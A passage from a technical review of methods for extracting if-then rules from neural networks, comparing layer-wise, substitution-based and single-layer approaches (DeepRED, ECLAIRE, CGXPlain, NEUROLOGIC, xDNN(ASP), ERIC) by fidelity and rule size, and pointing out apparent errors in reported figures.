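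So depth alone doesn't determine how well rules work. In the ReLU and tanh networks, rules worked worst in the layer directly before the one where they worked best, and a change in training was enough to make them work poorly in the best layer.

### The final layer

The results for the final layer also held for two other image networks, one trained on Fashion-MNIST and one on Olivetti Faces, a set of portraits of 40 people:

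| Images | Inputs to each final neuron | β = 0: fidelity (complexity) | β = 0.1: fidelity (complexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti Faces | 256 | 100% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.024) |
| MNIST | 128 | 99.6% (0.7) | 98.7% (0.06) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 99.3% (0.28) | 98.8% (0.06) |

Odense gives the full rule for one person in the Olivetti set. The network classifies an image as person 32 when at least three of these five conditions hold: neurons 71 and 154 are active, and neurons 228, 238 and 246 are not. This rule agrees with the network on every image and uses only 5 of the 256 inputs. The rule for "not person 32" is just as short and requires at least three of the five opposite conditions.

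The baseline for these percentages is high, because with ten equally common classes, a rule that never fires agrees about 90% of the time. For the Olivetti network, Odense and d'Avila Garcez evaluated the rules on the whole dataset, so no new faces were left to test them on.

The complexity scores can also mislead, because the formula divides by the longest rule possible for each layer. For MNIST, a score of 0.06 corresponds to about 220 literals when expanded, roughly the size of a 3-of-9 rule. With 1,024 inputs, the same score corresponds to around 10¹⁸ literals, and an M-of-N rule needs about 60 literals to reach that size when expanded. Equal scores therefore don't mean that the Fashion-MNIST rules are as readable as the MNIST ones, though a few very long rules may account for the Fashion-MNIST average.

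Odense and d'Avila Garcez also replaced the MNIST network's final layer with the rules. They made 1,000 adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The network misclassified all 1,000, while the longest rules classified 376 correctly. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the attack targeted the network rather than the rules, and the test set contained only images that had fooled the network. Almost any different classifier would get some of them right.

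Shorter rules did worse against attacks, with the share of correct answers falling from 37.6% for the longest rules to 19.2% for the shortest. Odense had expected compact rules to resist attacks because they ignore the many weak inputs that an attacker can push in the same direction. On the Olivetti network, the rules corrected only 12.5% of the images made with the same attack.

### The objection that concepts are spread over many neurons

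The poor results for the 128-neuron layer fit a general argument against explaining networks neuron by neuron. Frosst and Hinton (2017) note in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that deep networks use distributed representations, in which a pattern across many neurons stands for a concept. They argue that we can understand what activates a neuron in the first hidden layer, because its inputs are pixels or other known quantities, and what a neuron in the last hidden layer does, because it acts directly on the classes. For neurons in the layers between, we can understand neither. An active neuron's effect on the next layer depends on which other neurons in its own layer are active, so its role can't be clearly described in isolation.

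They add that a network can make reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak regularities in its training data. Some of these regularities are real and others are accidents of the sample, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two. They conclude that it is wise to stop trying to understand decisions through individual hidden neurons.

Frosst and Hinton's alternative is pedagogical, a "soft" decision tree that imitates the network. Each test applies a learned filter to the whole image and gives the probability of taking the right-hand branch. On MNIST, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when also trained on the network's predictions, compared with 99.21% for the network itself. The tree's decisions are easier to follow, but Frosst and Hinton say it works in a completely different way from the network.

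The results of Odense and d'Avila Garcez support Frosst and Hinton's objection where it is strongest, in the layers between the first and the last. The 128-neuron layer is one of these, and it has the many weak inputs that Frosst and Hinton describe. The good rules for the final layer are consistent with the objection, which exempts the effects of the last hidden layer. They also show that this exemption is useful in practice, because a class can depend on a handful of neurons out of hundreds. They do not show whether those neurons have a meaning a person would recognise.

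A layer may have a simple description even if a search for M-of-N rules over single neurons, with one threshold each, fails to find one. Odense tested one alternative by replacing a layer's neurons with its principal components, the weighted mixtures of neurons along which the activations vary most. The autoencoder's final layer became much easier to describe. The final layers of the other two networks, which had been easy to describe, became hard, and the remaining layers hardly changed. Odense calls these results inconclusive, but they suggest that training affects whether the useful units are single neurons or mixtures. If so, no single choice of unit would suit every network.

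More recent work on language models has weakened the claim that behaviour is always spread over many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb form, then kept the top-ranked neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct form. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it.

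Earlier comparisons had looked at the output of each block of neurons, after the network has mixed their activations together. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units there, so some of the apparent spreading across units came from measuring after this mixing. However, a list of 200 neurons is still far from a readable rule, and agreement in template sentences is a narrow task.

### Neurons that follow the rules of a board game

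Board games are a cleaner test because the facts a neuron might respond to are known exactly. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, which then flip to the player's colour. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation from the board position.

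For each neuron, they trained a regression tree, a decision tree whose leaves hold numbers instead of classes, on 6,000 games. The tree could test whether each square was empty or held the player's or the opponent's piece, which move had just been played, and which pieces that move had flipped. Each path could have at most four tests. They then split each tree's leaves into those with high activations and those with low ones. Joining the paths to the high leaves with "or" gives a rule for when the neuron is active. For example, one neuron's rule might be that a diagonal move to a certain square has just become legal.

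The conditions in these rules are facts about the board rather than states of earlier neurons, so the trees skip the layers in between. However, Singh and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the true board with the network's internal record of it, read from its activations. The rules can therefore be read as describing what a neuron does with information the network already holds.

In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Such neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, which previous research had linked to choosing legal moves, and less common in earlier layers, which build up the record of the board. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their averages,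 made its predictions much worse.

They also tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a particular diagonal and one along a particular row. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. If the rules are right, switching off these neurons should mostly harm the model's predictions in positions with the matching pattern.

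On average, the probability of the move fell by 0.057 for the matching pattern and 0.031 for the other. Large drops were more specific to the matching pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of matching cases and 8% of the others, and below a hundredth in 7.7% and 0.8%. The neurons contribute to the behaviour their rules describe, but in most positions the network could still find the move by other means.

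More than half of the neurons in layer 5 had no good tree. Some may need longer conditions, since a path with four tests can't express a conjunction of five separate facts. Others may respond to quantities that vary smoothly, or work only as part of a group, as Frosst and Hinton would expect.

### Rules for attention features

The rules extracted from OthelloGPT describe neurons that process one position in a sequence at a time. Transformers also have attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules for attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Their rules describe features rather than individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network, finds these features by expressing a set of activations as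 a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands.

An attention head compares the current token (a word or part of one) with each earlier token, assigns each a share of its attention, and adds up what they contribute. So an output feature is active when the current token attends to an earlier token that contributes to the feature. Friedman and colleagues calculate both the attention and the contribution from the head's weights. They take the 100 earlier-token features that contribute most to an output feature and, for each, the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs, turn the top pairs into rules, and join the rules with "or".

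They describe three forms of rule:

- A skip-gram rule requires one token somewhere before another. One feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An absence rule requires that something did not appear. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

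Absence rules correspond to the negated literals in an M-of-N rule, but they arise differently. A head's attention shares always sum to one, so "twitter" can suppress the feature just by drawing attention away from "://". The texts that activate a feature most would not reveal this, because none of them would contain the suppressing word. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding suppressing words to the start of texts that matched a skip-gram rule. The more copies they added, the lower the feature's activation. They found a suppressing feature for more than a quarter of the output features in the first layer, and for a larger share in later layers.

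About 100 skip-gram pairs were enough to describe most features well, but that is a long rule for a person to read. In later layers the rules fitted less well and needed more pairs. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it at all. It included few near misses, such as a text with "If" and "then" on which the feature stays inactive, so rules that fire too often would score only slightly lower.

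## Joining the layers into rules about the input

A rule that describes one hidden neuron in terms of others is of little use to a doctor who wants to know how a network uses a patient's test results. To get rules about the input, one can substitute for the hidden literals, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. This can produce thousands of rules even for a small network, so later methods make fewer substitutions or leave the hidden neurons in the rules.

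### Replacing one literal at a time

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), extended CRED, the tree-based method for networks with one hidden layer, to any number of layers. DeepRED handles one class at a time and works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the rule "if the output neuron for this class is above 0.5, then this class".
2. Grow a C4.5 tree that predicts whether that literal is true from the activations of the last hidden layer, and turn the tree into rules.
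3. For every literal in those rules, such as "neuron 7 is above 0.4", grow another tree from the activations of the layer below. Continue down to the input.
4. Merge the rules, starting at the output. Replace each hidden literal with the antecedents of the rules that conclude it, in every possible combination.
5. After each merge, delete rules that contradict themselves and literals that add nothing.

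Suppose one rule predicts a relapse if neurons A and B are both active. In the layer below, two rules give conditions that make A active, and three give conditions that make B active. Merging combines each of the two with each of the three, which produces six rules. If one of these requires the patient to be both over 65 and at most 46, no patient can satisfy it, and step 5 deletes it. If another requires both "over 65" and "over 67", only "over 67" is kept.

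The number of combinations grows quickly. A rule with three literals, each with four replacement rules, becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules after one layer. If every replacement rule also has three literals, each of the 64 merged rules has nine. Replacing those nine in the same way turns each merged rule into 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, for a total of about 16.8 million after two layers, minus any that the clean-up removes. In general, x rules with y literals each and z replacements per literal can become x × zʸ rules. The exponent y is the rule length, which tends to increase with each merge.

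Real trees are usually smaller than this, but the growth was still a serious problem for DeepRED. Zilke and colleagues tested it with various settings on five networks, four with two hidden layers and one with five. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded the limits of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. Most of the memory failures happened during merging. One network distinguished the digit 1 from all other digits in MNIST, and DeepRED could process it only after a separate step removed unnecessary input pixels.

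DeepRED's most impressive result came from the deepest network, which Zilke and colleagues built by hand to compute whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. After seeing 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED produced rules that were correct on all the others. A C4.5 tree trained on the same inputs and the network's outputs never did better than guessing. DeepRED succeeded because each of its trees had to learn only one small step of the calculation. With four inputs, for example, 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough to learn from, because they include every combination of the first two digits and of the last two. Joining the layers still produced 128 rules of eight literals each, because ordinary if-then rules can't express this function more briefly.

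A trained network may not divide its work so neatly. Two artificial tasks with trained networks compared DeepRED's rules with a C4.5 tree. When the class depended on which of two continuous inputs was larger, which trees express badly, DeepRED's best rules beat the C4.5 tree, mainly by being shorter. The C4.5 tree was shorter and more faithful when a tree could easily express the classes.

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation with a revised version called REM-D. It uses C5.0, merges each layer's rules as soon as they are available, and cleans up the result before moving to the layer below, so it grows no trees for literals that the clean-up has removed. The worst case is still exponential.

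They tested REM-D on METABRIC, a dataset of 1,980 breast cancer patients. The networks had hidden layers of 128 and 16 neurons and used the activity of about 1,000 genes to predict a property of the tumour. One task was to predict whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of treatment. The rules agreed with the network on 92.6% of patients, and the median run produced 103 rules with about five literals each. The other task was to distinguish ductal from lobular tumours, which look different under a microscope. On this task, the rules agreed with the network on 88.4% of patients, and the median run produced 137 rules.

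One of the rules predicts a ductal tumour if the gene CDH1 has an activity above 0.4 and OTUD6B has an activity above 0.35. Biologists already knew that CDH1 tends to be less active in lobular tumours. Close to 80% of the lobular rules that mention CDH1 set an upper limit on its activity, and all the ductal rules that mention it set a lower limit. A specialist can check rules about genes in this way, but not rules about hidden neurons.

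### How errors build up

When Odense and d'Avila Garcez measured rules layer by layer, they gave each layer's rules the network's real activations, so one layer's errors could not affect the next. Once the rules are joined, errors can pass from layer to layer. Suppose a rule has three literals, and the replacement for each matches the neuron on 97% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all three replacements are right on about 91% of inputs. If two more layers each reduce accuracy by the same factor, the whole chain is right on only 76%.

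The final answer can be right more often than that. For example, a wrong literal does no harm if another literal already makes the antecedent false. However, DeepRED and REM-D do not correct errors once they occur, because both methods train each tree to reproduce a neuron's real state, not to compensate for mistakes in the rules above it. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) note in *CGXplain* that every substitution contains some error, because inputs cannot perfectly describe every hidden layer, and that repeated substitution carries this error down through the layers.

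### Replacing a whole antecedent

ECLAIRE, the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids the multiplication by replacing the whole antecedent of a rule at once:

1. For each hidden layer separately, grow a C5.0 tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
2. For each rule, label every training input "true" if the whole antecedent holds for it and "false" if not.
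3. Grow a new tree that predicts this label from the raw input.
4. Turn each path that ends in "true" into a rule, with the class that the original rule predicted.
5. Pool the rules from all the layers. For a new input, each rule that fires counts as one vote for its class.

A hidden rule with three literals now needs one new tree instead of three. If that tree has four paths ending in "true", the result is four rules instead of 64. The total number of rules is the sum of the counts for each hidden rule. Depth also matters less for accuracy, because each final rule depends on two approximations whether the network has two hidden layers or twenty. One approximation goes from a hidden layer to the answer, and the other goes from the input to the antecedent.

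This design also limits the running time. A tree grown from N examples has at most N leaves, so each hidden layer gives at most N rules, and each rule needs one more tree. In the worst case, C5.0 takes time proportional to N²m to grow a tree from N examples with m features each, so growing N trees for each of d hidden layers takes time proportional to dN³m. ECLAIRE can also process the layers in parallel, while REM-D has to finish each layer before starting the next.

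ECLAIRE's rule sets also vary less in size between runs than REM-D's. Shams and colleagues found that the size of REM-D's sets varied greatly, and suggested that some trained networks are harder to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the variation to the way REM-D substitutes for literals. A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree, and combining literals magnifies the effect. If the number of replacements per literal rises from four to six, a rule with three literals expands into 216 rules instead of 64. The same increase in the number of "true" paths in ECLAIRE's single tree adds only two rules.

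### ECLAIRE's results

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and with a pedagogical C5.0 tree, which learns from only the inputs and the network's answers. They used six tasks:

- XOR has 1,000 rows of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The class depends on whether exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1, and the other eight are irrelevant.
- Two tasks use METABRIC, with the same design of network as in the REM-D study.
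- MAGIC has 19,020 simulated telescope recordings and asks which of them show gamma rays.
- MiniBooNE has 130,065 events from a particle detector and asks which come from electron neutrinos.
- Letters has 20,000 images of capital letters, each described by 16 measurements, and 26 classes.

The table gives fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets. The figures are averages over five splits of the data, and the numbers after "±" are standard deviations.

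| Task | Hidden layers | Network accuracy | ECLAIRE | REM-D | Pedagogical tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 64, 32, 16 | 96.6% | 91.4% (87 ± 16) | 88.2% (3,337 ± 6,281) | 53.0% (1) |
| METABRIC, receptors | 128, 16 | 97.9% | 94.7% (48 ± 15) | 92.3% (1,573 ± 2,936) | 93.0% (22 ± 3) |
| METABRIC, ductal or lobular | 128, 16 | 91.2% | 89.4% (30 ± 12) | 89.4% (71 ± 50) | 89.3% (13 ± 3) |
| MAGIC | 64, 32, 16 | 86.3% | 87.4% (396 ± 75) | 81.1% (3,617 ± 6,748) | 85.4% (58 ± 4) |
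| MiniBooNE | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 97.9% | 94.6% (1,485 ± 132) | 87.3% (1,183 ± 1,417) | 94.1% (151 ± 8) |
| Letters | 128, 64 | 95% | 55.7% (1,219 ± 71) | 4.0% (13,144 ± 10,369) | 60.3% (468 ± 10) |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a network accuracy of 97.9% for MiniBooNE, which must be a mistake. The rules agree with the network on 94.6% of inputs, so they can be at most 5.4 points less accurate than it. That would make them at least 92.5% accurate, but the paper reports 91.4%. The figure for the receptor task is also 97.9%, so they may have copied it by accident.

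REM-D's rule counts on XOR, MAGIC and the receptor task varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With only five runs, a standard deviation nearly twice the average means that a single run produced at least three quarters of all the rules. This is why Shams and colleagues reported medians. ECLAIRE's counts are much steadier on the same tasks, which supports the idea that substitution causes most of the variation. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods also used different limits on tree growth.

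ECLAIRE's rules for XOR very rarely used the eight irrelevant inputs, while many of REM-D's relied on them. ECLAIRE took 4 seconds on average to extract its rules, compared with nearly two minutes for REM-D. On MiniBooNE both methods took about 50 minutes, but REM-D was this fast only because its trees stopped splitting any group smaller than 2.5% of the data. With most less restrictive settings, it exceeded the six-hour limit. For every method, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported results from the setting that did best on the test data, so all these figures are probably a little too favourable.

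ECLAIRE improved fidelity over the pedagogical tree by only 0.1 to 2 points on METABRIC, MAGIC and MiniBooNE, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On the ductal-or-lobular task, both methods were less accurate than always answering "ductal", which is right for 91% of patients.

The worst results were on Letters. ECLAIRE's rules were 55.7% accurate, compared with 60.8% for the pedagogical tree and 95% for the network. REM-D did no better than guessing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that, with 26 classes, each hidden antecedent is true for only a few inputs, and that trees are bad at learning such rare conditions. Treating the raw input as an extra layer in step 1 raised ECLAIRE's accuracy to 64.9%.

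The choice of tree algorithm mattered much more. Replacing C5.0 with CART, another standard algorithm, raised the pedagogical tree's fidelity from 60.3% to 85.2% and ECLAIRE's from 55.7% to 85.3%. With CART, using the hidden layers made almost no difference to fidelity, although ECLAIRE used 3,706 rules and the pedagogical tree 1,094. Adding the raw input to ECLAIRE raised its fidelity to 88.8% but produced about 4,800 rules of 12 literals each, too many for a person to read.

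On MiniBooNE, running ECLAIRE on half the training data halved the extraction time and the number of rules, while fidelity fell by less than half a point. Using only every third hidden layer also roughly halved the time and the number of rules, with very little loss of fidelity. This suggests that rules from different layers largely repeat one another.

### What the hidden layers add

The pedagogical C5.0 tree learned nothing on XOR because C5.0 picks one test at a time by its information gain, and neither of the two relevant inputs helps predict the class on its own. A tree can start from the hidden neurons because they have already combined the two inputs. Since the failure comes from how C5.0 picks tests, it doesn't necessarily show that good rules require the hidden layers.

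Other rule learners don't have this difficulty. Bayesian Rule Sets searches for a small set of conjunctions. When Hemker and colleagues gave it only the XOR inputs and the network's answers, it reached 91.3% fidelity with nine rules, about the same fidelity as ECLAIRE. The pedagogical tree therefore did poorly because of C5.0, not because it ignored the hidden layers.

CGXPlain measures what the hidden layers add. It starts with pedagogical rules and then, for each hidden layer, learns further rules that predict where the pedagogical ones are wrong. It translates these directly into conditions on the input and keeps a rule only if it raises fidelity. CGXPlain learns rules by column generation, a linear programming technique that searches for useful conjunctions without listing them all. The user can set penalties for the number of rules and literals.

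On XOR, CGXPlain kept no rules from the hidden layers, and the pedagogical part had already reached 92.4% fidelity with an average of 3.6 rules. On the other four tasks (two from METABRIC, one from MAGIC, and one from FICO, a set of home-loan applications), the hidden layers raised fidelity by 0.5 to 1.3 points and added about two rules. Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers help more on harder tasks. The largest gain was on FICO, where the network is only just over 70% accurate. But they tested only five tasks, and on three of them fidelity varied between runs by at least as much as the gain.

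CGXPlain's rule sets are far smaller than ECLAIRE's. On the receptor task, for example, both have a fidelity of 94.7%, but CGXPlain uses 22 literals in total and ECLAIRE uses 138. CGXPlain also returns the same rules every time for the same network and data, whereas ECLAIRE's rules can change with the random seed. The comparison on FICO is less reliable because two of ECLAIRE's numbers are probably swapped. Hemker and colleagues report a fidelity of 66.5% and an accuracy of 84.9%, which is well above the network's own accuracy. If the numbers are swapped, ECLAIRE's fidelity is 84.9%, compared with 92.4% for CGXPlain.

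### Rules from one chosen layer

NEUROLOGIC, the method of Geng and colleagues, extracts rules from a single layer and states them in terms of that layer's neurons. For each class, it selects the neurons with the highest purity, each with its own threshold, and records which of them are active on each training input of the class. Every distinct pattern becomes a conjunction, such as "p₁ and p₂ and not p₃", and joining the conjunctions with "or" gives a rule for the class. This rule is long and contains literals that have little effect, so a decision tree is used to shorten it.

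The last step describes each hidden literal separately in terms of the input. For tabular data, the description can be a decision tree that predicts from the raw inputs whether the literal is true. Each description stays attached to its literal, so the rule counts add instead of multiplying. One hidden rule with three literals and four input rules for each literal makes 13 rules in total, whereas substituting every combination of input rules into the hidden rule would make 64. However, NEUROLOGIC learns each literal's description only from inputs of the literal's class. The description may be wrong for inputs of other classes, which could make the rule fire on them by mistake.

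Geng and colleagues tested the method on four of the tabular tasks, using the last hidden layer. Fidelity was 90.3% on XOR, 92.7% on the receptor task, 92.0% on the ductal-or-lobular task and 90.8% on MAGIC, all within 2.5 points of CGXPlain's. Extraction took between 1 and 17 seconds, while ECLAIRE took up to 4 minutes and CGXPlain up to 8.

They also conclude that NEUROLOGIC has much shorter rules, but they compare its average rule length with the total length of ECLAIRE's rule set. Their column for average clause length gives ECLAIRE 263 on XOR, which is too long to be sensible for a single rule. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report 87 rules with an average of 3.03 literals, which makes a total of about 263, and Hemker and colleagues print the same total. NEUROLOGIC's figures must be averages per rule, because some are too small to be totals. For example, 5.8 rules can't have a total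 of 3.7 literals.

The next table compares all three methods by the average number of literals per rule, with the approximate total for each rule set in brackets.

| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXPlain | NEUROLOGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3.0 (263) | 2.9 (10) | 6.8 (73) |
| METABRIC, receptors | 2.8 (138) | 3.7 (22) | 3.7 (21) |
| METABRIC, ductal or lobular | 2.5 (75) | 4.7 (32) | 2.7 (10) |
| MAGIC | 3.8 (1,513) | 1.6 (12) | 3.6 (22) |

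Hemker and colleagues report a total of 11.6 for CGXPlain on MAGIC, but the true figure must be at least 14. They print the same 11.6 for the pedagogical rules alone, which are only part of CGXPlain's larger set.

NEUROLOGIC's individual rules are therefore about as long as ECLAIRE's, except on XOR, where they are more than twice as long. Its rule sets are still much smaller because they contain far fewer rules. They are clearly smaller than CGXPlain's on one task, about the same size on another and larger on the remaining two. It is unclear whether NEUROLOGIC's counts include the trees that describe the hidden literals. If they don't, a reader has to read more than the table suggests to get from the input to the class.

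### From hidden neurons to words

The advantage of using a single layer is clearer for large networks. The six-layer transformer that Geng and colleagues tested, a version of DistilBERT with 66 million parameters, classifies tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. They started with 15 neurons per class, and after shortening, the average rule had about five literals. The 114 rules from the last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the network. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, so the rules and the network may still disagree on individual tweets.

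Few literals were negated, so these rules mostly depend on neurons that respond to signs of an emotion. The five purest neurons per class were often enough. Adding more could lower accuracy, especially in the first two layers, where the additional neurons were noisier.

Trees over raw inputs are impractical for text because the vocabulary is large. Geng and colleagues instead paired keywords with simple positions, such as "sad" at the end of a tweet or "lost" after the subject. They masked a keyword and, if an active rule stopped firing, linked the rule to that keyword and position. The main sadness rule in the first layer was linked mostly to common words such as "the", "of" and "when", while the one in the last layer was linked to words such as "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

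This test can miss words. If a tweet contains both "sad" and "depressing", masking either one alone may leave the rule active, although both words support it.

Using the keywords alone to find sad tweets gave an F1 score of 0.499. F1 combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of selected tweets that are really sad, and its maximum is 1. The keywords did clearly better than a standard dictionary of emotional words, which scored 0.297, but 0.499 is still low. The score isn't directly comparable with the 80.58% accuracy over all four emotions, but it suggests that the hidden rules lose much of their accuracy when keywords replace the neurons.

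### Keeping the whole chain

*xDNN(ASP)* keeps the neurons of every hidden layer. Like REM-D, it works down from the output, but it never substitutes one layer's rules into another's. It produces an answer set program with rules for every step from the input to the class.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has two binary inputs, hidden layers of four and two neurons, and one output. It learned to answer 1 if exactly one input is 1. The extracted program uses one neuron from each hidden layer, called A and B here. Their activations, rounded to two decimals, are:

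| Inputs | A (first hidden layer) | B (second hidden layer) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.22 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.75 | −0.23 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | −0.37 | 0 |

The program has six rules:

- if B is at most −0.37, then class 0;
- if not (B is at most −0.37), then class 1;
- if A is at most 0.22, then B is at most −0.37;
- if A is above 0.75, then B is at most −0.37;
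- if both inputs are at most 0, then A is at most 0.22;
- if both inputs are above 0, then A is above 0.75.

A is lowest when neither input is 1, higher when one is, and highest when both are. B is low when A is at either extreme, and a low B means class 0. Substitution would reduce the chain to two rules for class 0, one for when neither input is 1 and one for when both are. The result is shorter but no longer shows how the network gets the answer.

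Keeping the chain saves much space in larger networks. In the earlier example with three literals per rule and four replacements per literal, two layers of substitution gave 16.8 million rules, while keeping the hidden literals takes at most 1 + 12 + 144 = 157. The program can still be too long to read, because it grows in proportion to the network.

In the rule for class 1, "not" means "not shown to be true", so a missing rule can change the output. For example, without the last rule in the list, the program would also output class 1 when both inputs are 1. Each rule depends only on the layer below, so "not" can't lead to circular reasoning, and every input has exactly one set of conclusions.

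The exact threshold for "A is above 0.75" is 0.74552625, which is also A's activation for the inputs 0 and 1, so the literal is only just false there. But the finished program computes the literal from the inputs alone, so its answer would stay the same even if that activation were slightly higher.

The paper reports tests on two synthetic datasets. The first uses the same kind of XOR data as the ECLAIRE study. On it, the programs were between 92.6% and 94% accurate, the networks between 95.1% and 96.3%, and a decision tree trained directly on the data 84.4%. In the second, Modified-XOR, the class depends on whether an odd number of the first three inputs round to 1. The programs were between 80.7% and 83.4% accurate, the networks between 90.3% and 92.3%, and the tree 52.3%. The gap between programs and networks was about 2 points on XOR and about 9 on the harder Modified-XOR.

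On the XOR networks, the programs were more accurate on average than the rules from ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED. Their accuracy also varied less than that of ECLAIRE's rules, which in one setting were 99.5% accurate on one split of the data and about 65% on another. But these networks had only one hidden layer, so the test doesn't show how well longer chains work. The paper's "fidelity" measure compares the program's overall accuracy with the network's, so it can't show whether the two agree on individual inputs.

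Because the neurons remain in the program, one can count how often the rules use each of them. *xDNN(ASP)* scores a hidden neuron by multiplying the number of times it appears in consequents by the number of times it appears in antecedents. In a Modified-XOR network with 128 hidden neurons, a small group had most of the total score. A new network with 10 hidden neurons was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original, and its rules were 82.8% accurate, compared with 83.4%. The original was therefore larger than it needed to be, but the result doesn't show that the high-scoring neurons were the ones that mattered, because the smaller network wasn't made by removing the low-scoring neurons from the original.

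## Rules over the kernels of an image classifier

Rules about single pixels explain little, so methods for photographs extract rules over kernels instead. They keep the early layers of the network, treat each kernel in a late layer as one literal, and use these literals in rules that predict the class. ERIC and NeSyFOLD both work this way.

### Why whole kernels, and why only the last layers

VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Roughly speaking, the convolutional layers detect patterns and the dense layers weigh them to choose a class. In *Improving neural network interpretability via rule extraction*, Gomez Schnyder, Despraz and Peña-Reyes (2018) replaced a network's dense layers with a small set of rules, left the convolutional layers to detect patterns, and reported similar accuracy.

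Treating a whole kernel as one literal avoids a separate literal for every position in its grid. Townsend and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Bologna and Fossati, that uses single neurons from the last convolutional layer. This method classifies images using only the rules that replace the dense layers. The rules for the convolutional layers were too complex to use for classification, so they serve only as explanations.

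The last convolutional layer also has the kernels that are easiest to name. Padalkar and colleagues cite research showing that when a network learns to recognise scenes, kernels in this layer come to act as object detectors. Because the rules start at such a late layer, they leave most of the network unexplained. A rule can show that an active bed kernel leads to "bedroom", but not how the network detects a bed.

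### How ERIC builds and runs its program

ERIC can start from any convolutional layer, here called the entry layer. It builds the program in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and binarise every kernel from the entry layer onwards. For the classes, the network's own answer counts as "true" and the others as "false".
2. For each kernel after the entry layer, grow a tree that predicts from the kernels of the layer before whether this kernel is active. Do the same for the classes, using the last convolutional layer.
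3. Turn the paths that end in "true" into rules. No rules for "false" are necessary, because a kernel counts as inactive unless some rule shows that it is active.
4. Merge rules. "If A and B, then C" and "if A and not B, then C" become "if A, then C". "If A, then B" and "if A, then C" become "if A, then B and C".

A kernel in a middle layer is therefore the conclusion of one set of rules and a condition in the next. If the entry layer is layer 12, one rule might use two kernels in layer 12 to predict that kernel 7 in layer 13 is active, and another might use kernel 7 to predict "street".

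The tree algorithm resembles C4.5 but picks its tests by the Gini index instead of information gain. The Gini index of a group is the chance that two examples drawn from it at random have different classes. Townsend and colleagues chose it because it gave slightly higher fidelity in early experiments. The algorithm stops splitting a branch when it reaches a maximum depth or when it receives less than a minimum share of the images in the group it was split from.

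To classify a new photograph, the network processes it up to the entry layer, and the thresholds turn each kernel's norm into "true" or "false". The program then uses rules to work out the truth values of the kernels in each later layer in turn, and finally the class, so it needs activations only from the entry layer. ERIC skips the hidden dense layers and goes directly from the last convolutional layer to the classes, which is why its creators call it mostly decompositional but partly pedagogical.

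### ERIC on road scenes

Places365 is a large collection of photographs sorted by type of place. Townsend and colleagues took five kinds of road scene from it and trained a separate VGG16 network, from scratch, on each of the ten possible sets of three. They extracted rules from one layer at a time, trying layers 8 to 13 and tree depths of 1 to 5. Averaged over all these settings, the rules were about 15 points less accurate than the networks on validation images, which are set aside for choosing settings. The best setting was layer 13 with depth 5, where the average gap was about 10 points. The table gives test results for that setting.

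| Scenes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Number of rules | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, driveway, forest | 90.2% | 81.6% | 31 | 171 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 83.6% | 75.0% | 32 | 176 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 93.3% | 76.1% | 34 | 183 |
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| Desert, highway, street | 86.2% | 78.7% | 36 | 194 |
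| Driveway, forest, highway | 83.0% | 81.0% | 31 | 167 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |
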